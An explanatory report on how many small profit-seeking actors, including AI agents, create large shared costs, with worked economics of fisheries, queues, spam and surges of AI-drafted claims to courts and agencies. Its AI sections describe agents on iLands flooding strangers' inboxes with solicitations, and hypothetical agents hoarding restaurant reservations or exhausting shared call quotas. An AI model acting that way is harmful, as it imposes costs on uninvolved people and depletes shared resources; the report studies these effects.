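# Aggregate Externalities of Many Mildly Profit-Seeking Agents

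## How small private gains add up to a large shared cost

An externality, or external cost, is a cost of an action that falls on others instead of the actor. In the textbook case, factory smoke dirties the neighborhood and the neighbors pay for the extra soap. When very many actors each impose a small cost of this kind, the total, called the aggregate externality, can be large even though no single actor does anything worth a complaint. Junk email, traffic jams and overfishing all work this way. AI researchers have taken up the problem because software that can write messages, book tables and place orders on its own makes small actions very easy to multiply.

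In this report, a "mildly profit-seeking agent" is a person, company, human-run program or AI agent that pursues a modest gain, mostly within the rules, with no aim to harm and little effect alone. The term is not standard. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can use tools with some autonomy to take actions such as sending email or making purchases. The definition covers a freelancer who emails fifty strangers to ask for work, but excludes ransomware gangs, which aim to harm, and monopolists, which have a large effect alone. Mildly profit-seeking agents usually wear down a shared resource, something that many can use and that each use depletes. Examples include pastures and fish stocks and, more recently, reading time, network capacity and trust in search results.

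### A thousand senders

Suppose that 1,000 senders each gain $1 by sending one message to the same 1,000 people, and that each message costs each reader one cent, or about two seconds for someone whose hour is worth $18. One message costs its readers $10 in total. All 1,000 messages bring the senders $1,000 and cost the readers $10,000. The externality ratio, which is the external cost divided by the private gain of those who cause it, is 10.

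Each reader loses $10 in total but only one cent to any one sender, so no reader has a reason to pursue a sender when even a complaint costs more than a cent. A sender who stops on principle saves each reader only one cent. If the senders and readers are the same 1,000 people, each gains $1 from sending and loses $10 to the messages, ending up $9 worse off. Everyone still has a reason to send, because the sender keeps the whole dollar and bears only one cent of the message's cost.

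This result depends entirely on the assumption that a message costs each reader one cent. If it cost a twentieth of a cent, the readers would lose $500 while the senders gained $1,000, and the messages would be worth having. We therefore can't tell whether many small annoyances add up to a net loss without measuring how much each one costs.

### Real costs and mere competition

Arthur Pigou gave the idea its classic form in *The Economics of Welfare* (first published in 1920). One person provides a paid service to another and incidentally helps or harms third parties, and there is no practical way to collect payment for the help or compensation for the harm. Pigou's examples of harm include rabbits that stray onto a neighboring estate and motor cars that wear out the roads. His footnote on smoke closely resembles the case of the thousand senders. In 1918 the Manchester Air Pollution Advisory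 Board collected 100 comparable statements of weekly washing costs from working-class households in smoky Manchester and clean Harrogate. The Manchester households spent 7½ pence a week more on fuel and washing materials. Across a city of three quarters of a million people, that came to more than £290,000 a year, not counting labor.

Some losses to bystanders don't belong in this sum. When a new bakery sells a loaf for $2 where the old one charged $3, the old baker loses a dollar a loaf without having agreed to it, but the buyers gain that same dollar. Pigou thought it a fallacy to count such losses as a social cost, even when the old producer loses the sale altogether. To take the sale, the newcomer must offer a price so low that the old producer would have earned nothing on it, so the buyers save at least what the old producer used to earn. If such losses did count as a social cost, railways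 ought to have compensated the canals. Economists now call these losses pecuniary externalities. They can ruin people, and a government may have good reason to help, but they are not inefficiencies in themselves.

The test is whether the loss has a matching gain elsewhere, which can be hard to determine. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) counts higher electricity prices near data centers among the external costs of AI. It cites an Ohio utility that told households to expect a $27 increase in June 2025, partly because of data-center demand. To the extent that the price rose only because more buyers wanted the same power, the increase was a transfer from households to generators. To the extent that the utility built new lines for data centers and spread the bill over everybody, households paid for something that others use, which is a real external cost. The $27 probably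 includes both.

Competition can also use up real resources without producing anything. Pigou's example is advertising whose sole purpose is to move customers from one seller to another. If two rivals advertise equally hard, both spend money but their sales are the same as if neither had advertised.

### Free entry and the vanishing prize

The waste between two rivals has some limit because each can see what the other is doing. The waste is much greater under free entry, where anyone may join an activity as long as it is still profitable.

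If a $100 prize goes to one attempt at random and each attempt costs $1, then with 10 attempts, each is worth $10 on average, so more people try. With 50, each is worth $2, which is still more than it costs. Entry stops at about 100 attempts, when each is worth what it costs and the entrants have together spent $100 to win $100. Economists call a return above the cost of earning it a rent, and they call this outcome rent dissipation because competitors use up the rent by spending as much as the prize is worth to win it. One entrant still wins $100, so the activity may look lucrative from outside.

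Now suppose that someone has to read every attempt, at a cost of 50 cents each. A hundred attempts cost the reader $50. If software then cuts the cost of making an attempt from $1 to one cent, entry stops at about 10,000 attempts. The entrants still spend $100 in all and still make nothing on average, but the reader's bill rises from $50 to $5,000. This is much of the reason people worry about cheap AI agents. (Once entry has removed the profit, the net private gain is zero and the externality ratio has no finite value, so one has to compare the harm with the prize instead.) In practice the reader would stop long before 10,000, and the harm would then be that good attempts go unread along with the bad.

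In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), the economist H. Scott Gordon worked out this logic for sea fisheries, arguing that what people called depletion or overexploitation was a symptom of the sea yielding no economic rent. In a hypothetical fishing ground, each boat's daily catch is worth $100 minus $1 for every boat on the ground, and each boat costs $20 a day to run. Boats keep arriving until the catch per boat falls to $20, which happens at 80 boats. Together they land $1,600 of fish a day at a cost of $1,600, whereas 40 boats would land $2,400 of fish at a cost of $800.

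The forty-first boat earns its owner $39 but thins out the fish, which costs the 40 boats already there $1 each, or $40 in total. Each later boat also takes away more than it adds. Newcomers still join because they look only at the average catch, which is what they will get. "This is why fishermen are not wealthy," Gordon wrote, in a line Karpoff (2021) quotes when reviewing the theory in *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’*.

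Karpoff adds two qualifications. First, the whole prize disappears only if all the entrants are alike. If 20 of the 100 attempts in the earlier example had cost 50 cents instead of $1, those entrants would have kept $10 among them, and in real markets the efficient operators do keep something. Second, waste doesn't require a crowd. Two fishers with equal access to the same water can waste money racing each other to the best spot. So evidence of waste on a shared resource does not by itself show that many small agents caused it, since a couple of big ones may have.

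### Three ways in which harm grows with numbers

In the example of the thousand senders, harm grows in proportion to the number of senders. Costs of this kind are the easiest to manage, because halving the activity halves the damage.

Anything with a fixed capacity behaves worse. Picture one clerk, or one server, that takes requests in order of arrival and can finish 100 an hour on average. In the simplest standard model, where requests arrive at random and the time to handle each one varies at random, the average time a request spends in the system, handling included, is

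time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

At 90 arrivals an hour, the wait is 6 minutes. At 99 it is an hour, so 10 percent more traffic makes the wait ten times as long. At 100 the line grows without limit.

The delay that a request causes other people rises even faster. One extra request makes the line one place longer until the line next empties, and near capacity it rarely empties. In the same model, the total delay to everyone else is arrivals / (capacity − arrivals)².

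| Arrivals per hour (capacity 100) | Average time for each request | Delay that one extra request causes to all others together |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 90 | 6 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 99 | 1 hour | 99 hours |

If a request sent at the busiest time adds 100 hours of waiting in total, with one hour falling on the sender and 99 on strangers, the sender weighs only their own hour when deciding whether to send it. Waits in real queues rarely grow that long, because people give up and operators add staff or machines. But people who give up go without the service, and extra staff and machines cost money.

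The requests in the top and bottom rows are identical. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) argued from cases like this that whether an act is wrong depends on the state of the system when someone performs it. A lone frontiersman could throw waste in the river without harming anyone, but the same habit is intolerable in a city. This makes blame hard to assign, because all 99 requests contribute equally to the congestion and the last is no worse than the first.

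Harm can also come suddenly, when many agents act at the same time. If 1,000 agents each send one request an hour at unrelated moments, a server receives about 17 a minute. If they all react to the same signal within the same minute, it receives 1,000 in that minute and none for the rest of the hour. A server that can handle 100 requests a minute would fail under the second pattern, even though the hourly total is the same. AI agents may be especially prone to acting at once because many of them run on the same few models. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave groups of 50 agents built on GPT models a choice of two roads. Adding one sentence, which warned that others might follow a routing tip, made the agents crowd one road and leave the other nearly empty.

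### From the pasture to AI agents

Hardin's essay also gave the subject its best-known image, a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one more animal gets its full value, which Hardin writes as nearly +1. The harm from overgrazing is −1, but all the herdsmen share it, so the animal's owner bears only a fraction. Every herdsman reasons this way and adds another animal, and the pasture fails. The sender's dollar and cent have the same structure.

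Hardin then applied the argument to putting things into a commons rather than taking them out. The examples range from sewage to "distracting and unpleasant advertising signs", which are similar to spam. Hardin also criticized the supersonic airliner that the US government was paying to develop. By Hardin's figures, it would disturb 50,000 people for every passenger it carried from coast to coast three hours faster. Three hours divided among 50,000 people is about a fifth of a second each. If one values everybody's time equally, a noise that took even one second of each person's attention would have outweighed the passenger's gain nearly five to one.

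Hardin's essay was mainly an argument for coercive limits on population growth, and economists have objected to more than that conclusion. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that the theory is usually credited to Gordon and another economist, Anthony Scott, whom Hardin does not mention. Karpoff objects that Hardin blamed free choice and growing numbers in a finite world, whereas on Gordon's account the pasture fails because nobody has the right to keep anyone else off it. Hardin's diagnosis implies that there should be fewer agents, but if open access is the cause, a good rule about access might let a great many in safely.

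Karpoff's argument is the stronger one for fisheries and pastures, but it fits newer shared resources less well. The owner of an inbox already has the right to exclude messages, but has to spend two seconds on each one to find out whether to exclude it.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas to AI agents in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They sort failures among agents into miscoordination (agents with the same goal get in each other's way), conflict and collusion. Commons problems count as conflict even without hostility, because their definition covers any outcome among agents with partly different goals in which someone could have done better without anyone else doing worse. In a near-term example they call very low-stakes, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can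 choose later and cancel the rest. They also expect profit-seeking companies to deploy agents that draw on communication networks, web services and roads, and warn that without some governance these resources could soon be depleted or open only to a powerful few.

Only the effort involved has changed in the restaurant example. A person could always have telephoned forty restaurants, but hardly anyone did because it was tedious. Hammond and colleagues observe that many social arrangements function only because people are limited in number and in what they can do. Free reservations are one such arrangement, because the tedium of booking discouraged people from making many of them, though nobody noticed this until software removed the tedium.

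Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) extend this scene in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. Three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings for their users, the restaurants' software responds by overbooking, and the evening ends with empty tables in fully booked restaurants. Both scenes are hypothetical. The agents need not belong to rivals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a single organization whose agents share a fixed daily allowance of paid calls to an online service and exhaust it while each pursues its assigned task.

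Whether AI makes such problems worse on balance is an open question. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* presents the argument that competition among AI agents could force everyone into outcomes nobody wants, but notes that AI might also improve these situations, and that the improvement would not obviously be smaller than the harm. Hammond and colleagues also acknowledge that AI systems could monitor agreements or mediate between the parties. But somebody has to organize an agreement before it can help, whereas a sender gains from one more message immediately.

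### Neither one bad system nor a conspiracy

Much of the writing on AI risk concerns a single powerful misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that makes paperclips regardless of the harm to humanity. Correcting or stopping that one system removes the danger, but stopping one of the thousand senders saves each reader only a cent.

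Making each agent more faithful to its user does not solve the problem either, because the user does want the job or the table. Hammond and colleagues conclude that aligning each agent with its user is not enough, and that faults tolerable in one system may compound across many. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) calls it a "system-level alignment failure" when individually harmless actions combine, through a shared environment, into avoidable public harm.

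A properly aligned agent would arguably care about the readers as well as its user. That would help with the thousand senders, where each message withheld saves $10, but much less under free entry. If ten conscientious entrants drop out of the $100 draw, every remaining attempt is worth more than it costs, so ten others take their places. Karpoff makes the same point about a fisher who holds back but cannot stop others from coming. The agents' concern for others could help somewhat more if a handful of companies supply the models behind most agents, because one design decision could then restrain thousands of entrants at once.

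This problem also differs from collusion, which, as Hammond and colleagues describe it, generally means secretive cooperation between parties at the expense of others. Colluders gain by coordinating, and an investigator can look for the messages they exchanged. Mildly profit-seeking agents need no contact with each other and may not know that the others exist. Often they would be better off if they could collude. If a hundred entrants agreed to make a single attempt at the $100 prize and split the winnings, they would clear $99 between them instead of nothing, and whoever reviews the attempts would have one to read instead of a hundred.

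## Unwanted messages: from bulk email to AI agents seeking work

Spam is the closest real match to the thousand senders, and economists have estimated its cost more thoroughly than that of most similar harms. Their best-known estimates are historical, dating from around 2012, when the spam they covered advertised pills, fake watches and pirated software. AI agents were sending strangers a different kind of email in 2026, and the evidence about it is still mostly anecdotal.

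### When a message is worth sending

A seller who writes to strangers gains from one more message whenever

response rate × profit per sale > cost of the message

The break-even response rate is the cost per message divided by the profit per sale. A printed sales letter costs up to about $1 to produce and deliver, so if a sale brings in $50, the sender needs one buyer for every 50 letters, or 2 percent. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012), the standard economic study of the trade, put the price of sending email through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at $20 to $50 per million messages, according to *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*. At $50 per million, a single $50 sale covers the cost of a million messages. Stop Junk Mail (2012), a British campaign site that reviewed the study, gives the same break-even rates, roughly 2 percent for post and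 0.0001 percent for spam.

The rule ignores the burden on readers. For each sale at break-even, the postal advertiser bothers 49 people who don't buy, and the spammer sends 999,999 useless messages. A low price per message therefore increases the amount of mail and also makes it worthwhile to write to people who are very unlikely to be interested.

In the spring of 2008, computer scientists measured the response rate to real spam by infiltrating Storm, a botnet advertising an online pharmacy. Storm's operators relayed instructions through some of the hijacked machines, and the researchers ran eight such relays themselves. They changed the links in the outgoing spam so that anyone who clicked landed on an imitation pharmacy that took no payment details. Over 26 days they altered almost 350 million pharmacy messages. Blacklists blocked three quarters of them, and the remaining 82 million led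 to 28 attempted purchases, as Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) recounts. The messages drew about 10,000 clicks, according to lecture notes in MIT's *The economics of spam*.

The campaign made 28 sales, or one for every 12 million messages sent. The average order was a little under $100, so a sender who kept half of that would have earned about $4 per million messages. Hiring someone else's botnet cost around $80 per million at the time, so a small trader who paid that price would have lost nearly all of the money. The researchers inferred that Storm's owners were probably sending the pharmacy spam themselves, from machines they had already hijacked. Twenty-eight sales is thin evidence, and the researchers warned against using their rate elsewhere, but the result raises doubt about whether small senders could profit from this trade at all.

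### What the readers paid

*Stop Junk Mail* used the original inputs to recalculate Rao and Reiley's published estimate of time spent reading spam. The inputs assumed that spammers sent 90 billion messages a day and that 1.2 percent reached an inbox. Each message that did took the recipient five seconds to deal with, and the recipient's time was valued at $25 an hour.

90 billion × 1.2% × 365 = 394 billion messages a year

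394 billion × 5 seconds = 547.5 million hours

547.5 million hours × $25 = $13.7 billion

Software, servers and staff to fight spam added $6.5 billion, for a total of about $20 billion a year. Rao and Reiley estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. They therefore put the externality ratio at around 100 to 1.

A May 2012 draft by Reiley and Rao put spam's ratio at least 100 times that of automobile pollution and three times that of car theft, which implies a ratio of at most about 1 for driving and a little over 30 for car theft. Cars may well do more total damage than spam, but their ratio is lower because drivers also get a great deal out of driving, which is why hardly anyone wants to ban it.

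Several of the inputs are uncertain. The 90 billion messages went to recipients worldwide, but the study's abstract assigns the cost to American firms and consumers. The five-second reading time may also be too long. The economist Joshua Gans, who discussed the paper at a conference, asked around and got an answer closer to one second. In Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), Gans cut the reading cost to $2.8 billion on that basis. Gans also noted that the technology spending is income to security firms. Most of that income presumably pays for real work, but the firms' profit is a transfer of the kind Pigou excluded.

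The $200 million figure is also doubtful, because it measures revenue, which is larger than the private gain. Many spammers worked as affiliates, independent advertisers whom a merchant's program pays a commission on each sale. Slides by Savage (2013) show such a program keeping about 16 percent of revenue as profit. Krebs on Security (2012) reports that three pharmacy programs paid 30 to 40 percent of revenue to their affiliates. Together, the programs and their affiliates kept about half of revenue, before the affiliates' own expenses.

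Some people did want the pills that spam advertised. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) treat honest commercial spam as ordinary advertising and argue that some people want to receive it. Repeat orders made up 27 percent of revenue at one large pharmacy program and 38 percent at another. If buyers valued their purchases at twice what they paid, the total benefit would double.

| Assumption | Yearly external cost | Yearly private gain | Ratio |
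|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | $20 billion | $200 million | 100 |
| One second per message | $9.3 billion | $200 million | 46 |
| One second per message, no technology costs | $2.8 billion | $200 million | 14 |
| Gain is half of revenue | $20 billion | $100 million | 200 |
| Buyers gain as much as they pay | $20 billion | $400 million | 50 |

The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but the time people lost to spam was probably worth more than $200 million. Spread over the 394 billion messages that reached an inbox, that sum comes to a twentieth of a cent each. A second is worth more than that even to someone who values an hour at $2, so the lost time could have been worth less than $200 million only if people dismissed each message in less than a second on average.

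Stop Junk Mail makes a more basic objection, calling it nonsense to count the time people lose to spam as a loss to the economy. If all the spam went to Americans, each internet user there would get 4.4 messages a day and lose 22 seconds, or 15 cents at the average wage, but the site argues that nobody would have earned 15 cents in that time. This is a fair objection to using the average wage and to the phrase "cost to the economy". But time has some value to people who aren't at work, and an annoyance of 15 cents a day would come to about $55 a year. The total would be zero only if the 22 seconds were worth nothing, which is a stronger claim than that they are worth little.

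### Filters and their side effects

Rao and Reiley estimated that without filters, people would have received about 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion a year. They cautioned against taking this number literally, because people would probably have stopped using email first. Digitopoly concludes that the $8 billion to $20 billion actually spent or lost each year is the price of an open system in which strangers can write to you.

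Spammers adapted to each defense. Filters looked for words and links that recurred in messages users had marked as spam, so spammers misspelled the words and used many web addresses that led to the same shop. They also cast "not spam" votes of their own. In four months of data from 2009, users who had never marked a message as spam cast 63 percent of Yahoo Mail's "not spam" votes, according to Conversable Economist. When providers began blocking the network addresses of known spam machines, spammers turned to botnets, which had many addresses, and to free webmail accounts, because no one could realistically reject all mail from Yahoo or Gmail. In 2011 Yahoo received 2.5 million sign-ups a day. It shut down a quarter of the new accounts at once and another quarter within a week.

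Providers added CAPTCHAs to slow the sign-ups. These were puzzles with distorted letters, meant to be readable by people but not by programs. Spammers used image-recognition software to solve them, so providers made the puzzles harder, until many legitimate users struggled with them. Some spammers then relayed the puzzles to visitors of pornography sites, who solved them in return for a free picture. Others hired people to solve them. The advertised price of a thousand solutions fell from nearly $10 in 2007 to $1 in 2009.

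Even this small price helps the defenders, because a million messages bring in only a few dollars. If solving puzzles costs a tenth of a cent per new account, and each account sends 100 messages before the provider closes it, the puzzles add $10 to the cost of sending a million messages, more than twice what Storm's pharmacy spam earned on the figures above.

Filtering lowers the response rate to spam but does not change the cost of sending it. If a filter stops three quarters of a spammer's messages, the spammer can make up the lost sales by sending four times as many, and will do so as long as each message still earns more than it costs. Better filters can therefore protect readers while increasing traffic. Spam made up 80 to 90 percent of all email in the years before 2012, when the share began to fall, according to Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013). Hern (2012), in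 *The economics of spam*, quotes Rao and Reiley's estimate that mail servers needed more than five times the capacity they would have needed without spam. Filters also put some good mail in the junk folder, which harms people who miss an important message there.

Filtering also has the less obvious effect of favoring large email companies. A provider with hundreds of millions of users sees each new spam campaign early and collects far more votes on it than a small provider can. Reiley and Rao conclude that these economies of scale helped to concentrate email in a few companies. Digitopoly names Yahoo, Microsoft and Google, and points out that firms with an advantage in fighting spam have little reason to want it eliminated. Security companies have even less, because they sell products for fighting it. Some companies that could stop the messages earn money from them directly. MIT's notes describe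 Chinese mobile carriers that collected a fee on each spam text and so had an incentive to let the texts continue.

### A few large senders

Rao and Reiley describe the early spam trade as a diffuse network of independent spammers who ran their own online stores. By 2012 it had become a specialized industry in which merchants, botnet operators and advertisers each did one part of the work.

Rustock, the largest botnet on record, had infected more than a million computers and could send 30 billion messages a day. In March 2011, Microsoft and several partners seized the servers that controlled it under court orders. Global spam fell by about a third around the same time. A single mildly profit-seeking agent could not reduce the total that much by quitting.

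Each pharmacy program had hundreds of affiliates advertising for it, but the top 10 percent brought in 75 to 90 percent of revenue, according to Krebs on Security. Anyone could join some of the programs, which paid only commission and so lost nothing on affiliates who failed. Savage told the site that most affiliates were "just wasting their time". In one open program the median affiliate earned $292 a year, while the five best earners across the programs each made over $1 million in twelve months. Earnings should be roughly this unequal when anyone can enter and entrants differ in skill, as Karpoff said of fishers.

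Revenue is an imperfect measure of harm, because an affiliate who sells nothing may still have sent millions of messages. The unsuccessful majority of affiliates could have caused more of the annoyance than their share of sales suggests. But Rustock alone sent so much of the spam that a few operators must have been responsible for a large part of it.

Payments were even more concentrated. Researchers who placed test orders found that three banks handled card payments for over 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in their sample. According to MIT's notes, after pharmacy and software companies complained, Visa classed drug sales as high-risk and explicitly banned illegal ones. Some programs responded by demanding photo identification to block researchers' test purchases, which also put off real customers.

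Most of this spam was also illegal somewhere. The senders hijacked other people's computers, and many of the merchants sold counterfeit watches or prescription drugs without prescriptions. Digitopoly suggests calling it criminal entrepreneurship. The history of spam is good evidence that cheap messages can cost readers many times what the messages earn. It is weak evidence that large numbers of small, mostly law-abiding senders will cause such a harm, because such senders mostly didn't cause the harm from spam.

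### Agents looking for work

The iLands case of September 2026 fits that description much better. iLands is a platform where people set up AI agents that try to earn money online. The agents email journalists, lawyers and academics, offering small services for a fee, and can use what they earn to pay for the computing they run on. In principle, the owner keeps any profit. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, lists some offers sent to the news site 404 Media. One agent offered to check an article's facts for $20. Another had found small errors in obscure, out-of-print maps, and a third asked for payment to explain what an AI agent is.

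Jeff Sebo, an academic at New York University who writes about AI consciousness, first noticed the emails on September 9 and counted roughly 40 in about a week. Some arrived within half an hour of each other. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for money, either as a donation or as payment for work. Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, apologized and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the messages, but that "the burden on recipients is just as real." The company added an unsubscribe link and said it was considering limits on how often agents can write and checks to stop several agents from contacting the same person.

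Tang based the statement on the company's own review. If it is right, the case is nearly a pure example of an aggregate externality. One polite email about one's research is hardly a nuisance, and no one planned the other 39. The agents probably converged on Sebo because they had similar models and similar goals, searched for people interested in AI minds, and found the same name. That would be correlated action, like the crowding onto one road in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment.

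However, the platform bears some responsibility. iLands set the terms on which all of the many small senders worked. It exists so that agents can earn money, and an agent without customers has an obvious reason to look for some, whether or not it is told to. The company also had the means to reduce the harm, as it showed by quickly adding an unsubscribe link.

The agents apparently earned very little. Two of the emails to 404 Media offered tips about the agents' own labor market, one under a heading about agents selling while "almost nobody's buying". By the sender's rule, a seller without buyers should stop, but that takes time, and under free entry new sellers can arrive as fast as unsuccessful ones leave.

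Similar messages have come from outside iLands. In early September the security expert Bruce Schneier published two of them on his blog, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The writer of one claimed to be an autonomous agent with a wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn it into $10. The writer described running into obstacles such as CAPTCHAs and blocked network addresses, but did not ask for money. When a reader suggested that a person might be posing as a machine, Schneier answered "Possibly", adding that both emails read like AI writing.

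### Personal letters in bulk

Bulk spam cost little to send because every copy was nearly the same. A personal letter was more likely to get an answer, but someone had to write it. Ten minutes of work at $25 an hour costs about $4.20, so a person offering a $20 job by individually written email needs a success rate above one in five to break even. Language models remove most of that cost while keeping the message personal. This changes both sides of the sender's rule, because each message costs less than one written by hand and is more likely to get an answer than bulk email.

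Suppose an agent can research and write an email for one cent. If a generic pitch for a $20 job succeeds once in 10,000 tries, each message brings in a fifth of a cent and the sender loses money. If mentioning the reader's own work raises the success rate to one in 1,000, each message brings in two cents, twice its cost. These rates are invented to illustrate how personalization can make a losing campaign profitable.

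Readers take longer to recognize customized mail as junk. If each message in the example takes 15 seconds, 1,000 messages use up about $104 of readers' time and earn the sender a net $10. This ratio of about 10 to 1 is much lower than the ratio for botnet spam, because the agent needs far fewer messages per sale. A given reader could still be worse off if more of the messages reach the inbox.

In *Laying it on thick*, the writer Robin Sloan (May 2026) reports a sharp increase in emails that look like the product of a single instruction telling an AI to find 500 people to whom the user should promote a new project and send each a customized message. Some of the projects are half commercial and others appear to be creative hobbies, so the senders are a good match for the mildly profit-seeking agent, and there may be a great many of them. Sloan considers these emails worse than an ordinary mass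 mailing because they feign an interest the sender doesn't have.

Sloan also identifies a harm that the botnet estimates leave out. The fake letters raise the "noise floor", which makes it harder for sincere people to get their email read. A reference to someone's lesser-known work used to be fairly good evidence that the writer had spent an evening with it. Once software can produce the reference for a cent, it is no longer evidence of that, and busy people will stop giving any stranger the benefit of the doubt. The shared resource is the trust that made a stranger's letter worth opening, and both sincere writers and readers lose it.

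### Whether filters will hold

Koebler opens the iLands report by crediting Google and other email providers with largely solving the spam problem, and accuses generative AI companies of undoing that progress. The 2012 figures support the first claim for inboxes, since only about one spam message in 80 got through. But companies had to spend money on filters, and the filters favored large providers.

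The evidence about messages from AI agents comes from a few recipients, mostly journalists and writers whose public addresses make them easy for agents to find. One scholar of AI consciousness, for example, received forty emails in a week. Such reports are weak evidence of what most people receive, and they can't show whether unwanted email as a whole has grown.

Filters may nevertheless have more trouble with this mail. Older filters detected repetition in the wording, the links or the behavior of newly created accounts. A customized letter repeats little, and in the cases Sloan describes it comes from the sender's own long-standing account. The mail is also harder to classify because recipients differ on whether it is unwanted. Almost everyone considers a botnet's pill advertisement junk, but an offer to check an article's facts for $20 may be welcome to one editor and a nuisance to another,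 and a human freelancer could have written the same words.

Some unwanted mail is easier to control because it comes through a single company. The company behind iLands can limit its agents and now lets people unsubscribe from all of them at once. An email provider can also block a platform that refuses to do either. Nothing comparable works against 500 hobbyists who each send 500 letters from their own accounts, or 250,000 in total. A recipient who complained to one of them would stop, at most, that person's next letter. Older proposals to charge a little postage on each email, or to require some computing work before sending it, would reach these senders but would also burden everyone else who sends email.

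## Legitimate requests that overwhelm courts, agencies and reviewers

The law usually obliges courts to answer lawsuits and benefits offices to answer claims, whereas an editor can delete an AI agent's offer of fact-checking unread. The effort of making a request used to protect courts and agencies from being overwhelmed. Language models have removed much of that effort, and officials in many countries now report more requests, longer requests, or both. The problem is harder than spam because most of the people making these requests are acting in good faith and many have a good case.

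### What the paperwork used to do

Suppose a benefit is worth $200 and applying takes most people four hours, which is worth $100 if they value their time at $25 an hour. Ana has an 80 percent chance of success, so she expects $160 and applies. Ben has a 25 percent chance, so he expects $50 and doesn't apply. Carla's claim is as good as Ana's, but she struggles with official language and would need ten hours, so she doesn't apply either. If a language model cuts the time to ten minutes for everyone, worth about $4, all three apply.

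The agency now has three applications to read instead of one, and their average chance of success has fallen from 80 percent to 62 percent. The paperwork had limited how many people applied, and it had also made an application fairly good evidence of a serious claim. It did both crudely, because it kept out Carla as well as Ben.

If each file takes $50 of staff time, the agency's costs rise by $100. But Ana saves $96 worth of her own time, and the $200 payments are transfers, so the net cost to society is $4. Cheaper applications can therefore strain an agency badly while costing society very little.

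*Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026), a blog post about AI and academic publishing, quotes a design principle from computer networking that a service is vulnerable if a request takes less effort to make than to fulfill, even when every request looks valid. By that standard, a form that takes four hours to fill in and two hours for an official to read is safe, but it becomes vulnerable if applicants can fill it in within ten minutes.

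### Eighty-four suspected floods

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, searched for such surges in 12 countries, across 13 kinds of government business ranging from health services to freedom-of-information requests. An AI model with web access proposed 2,288 services that might be affected. Other AI calls gathered evidence on nearly all of them, and a human reviewer decided which to keep. Each case had to meet three criteria:

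- There was a plausible, specific way for AI to make the service cheaper to use.
- Official statements or another good source showed a matching change in demand. Rising numbers alone did not count.
- An official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI.

Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions passed screening. Officials said AI was involved in 58 of them, and only outside sources said so in the other 26. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim. Only 25 cases have volume figures over time, and some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

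They argue that any other explanation would require many independent sources to have made the same mistake. It is doubtful that the sources are independent, because officials with backlogs have a motive to blame AI and officials everywhere read similar news. On the other hand, the third criterion excluded more candidates than any other, so the search probably missed surges that nobody had publicly linked to AI.

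The number of requests rose in 50 of the cases, and requests became longer or more complex in 76. Both happened in 42, including Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over welfare benefits. Some of these courts largely attribute a 55 percent rise in caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Claimants there contest refusals more often because doing so has become easy, though there is no evidence that they win more often. Whether requests become more numerous or longer affects which remedy would help, since a limit of one claim per person does not limit the length of letters.

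Easily produced AI text caused 87 percent of the cases, and people generally submitted it by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of agents working through government websites on their own. Officials might not notice such agents, because AI use is harder to recognize in a ticked box than in a long complaint written in a chatbot's style. Few of the cases involved bad faith. In Brazil some people sought disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and a few organized campaigns elsewhere filed information requests or challenges to voter rolls in bulk.

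Commercial intermediaries have an incentive to increase the number of claims. Claims companies handle a complicated procedure for a customer in return for a share of the proceeds. They have long submitted templated claims in bulk for delayed flights and, in Britain, personal injuries, and some now advertise their use of AI. A company that takes a quarter of the $200 benefit expects $12.50 from Ben's weak claim, so it will sign him up as soon as filing costs less than that. Each claim is still small, but one large business may file thousands of them, which gives governments someone to regulate. In the Netherlands, where property owners can object to a municipal valuation, a narrow reform stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain types of requests.

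### More lawsuits, and more in each one

The most detailed figures come from the US federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analyzed more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding prisoners' suits. From fiscal 2005 to 2022, people without lawyers were involved in an average of 23,210 new cases a year. In fiscal 2025 the number was 41,490, and their share of all cases had risen from about 11 percent to 16.8 percent. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) counts 29,323 for 2026 as of May.

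Shah and Levy also counted the docket entries (motions, responses and orders in the official record) from each case's first 180 days. By the second quarter of 2025, the average case without a lawyer generated 23.3 entries, up 38 percent from 16.9 before ChatGPT. Total entries per court rose 158 percent, which implies that the number of cases grew by about 87 percent (2.58 / 1.38 = 1.87). Most of the extra activity therefore came from growth in the number of cases.

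The share of these cases resolved within 180 days has stayed within its 2015 to 2019 range, even though the courts have more of them and only Congress can add permanent federal judgeships. The courts seem to have absorbed the increase so far, presumably through extra work for judges, clerks and opposing lawyers.

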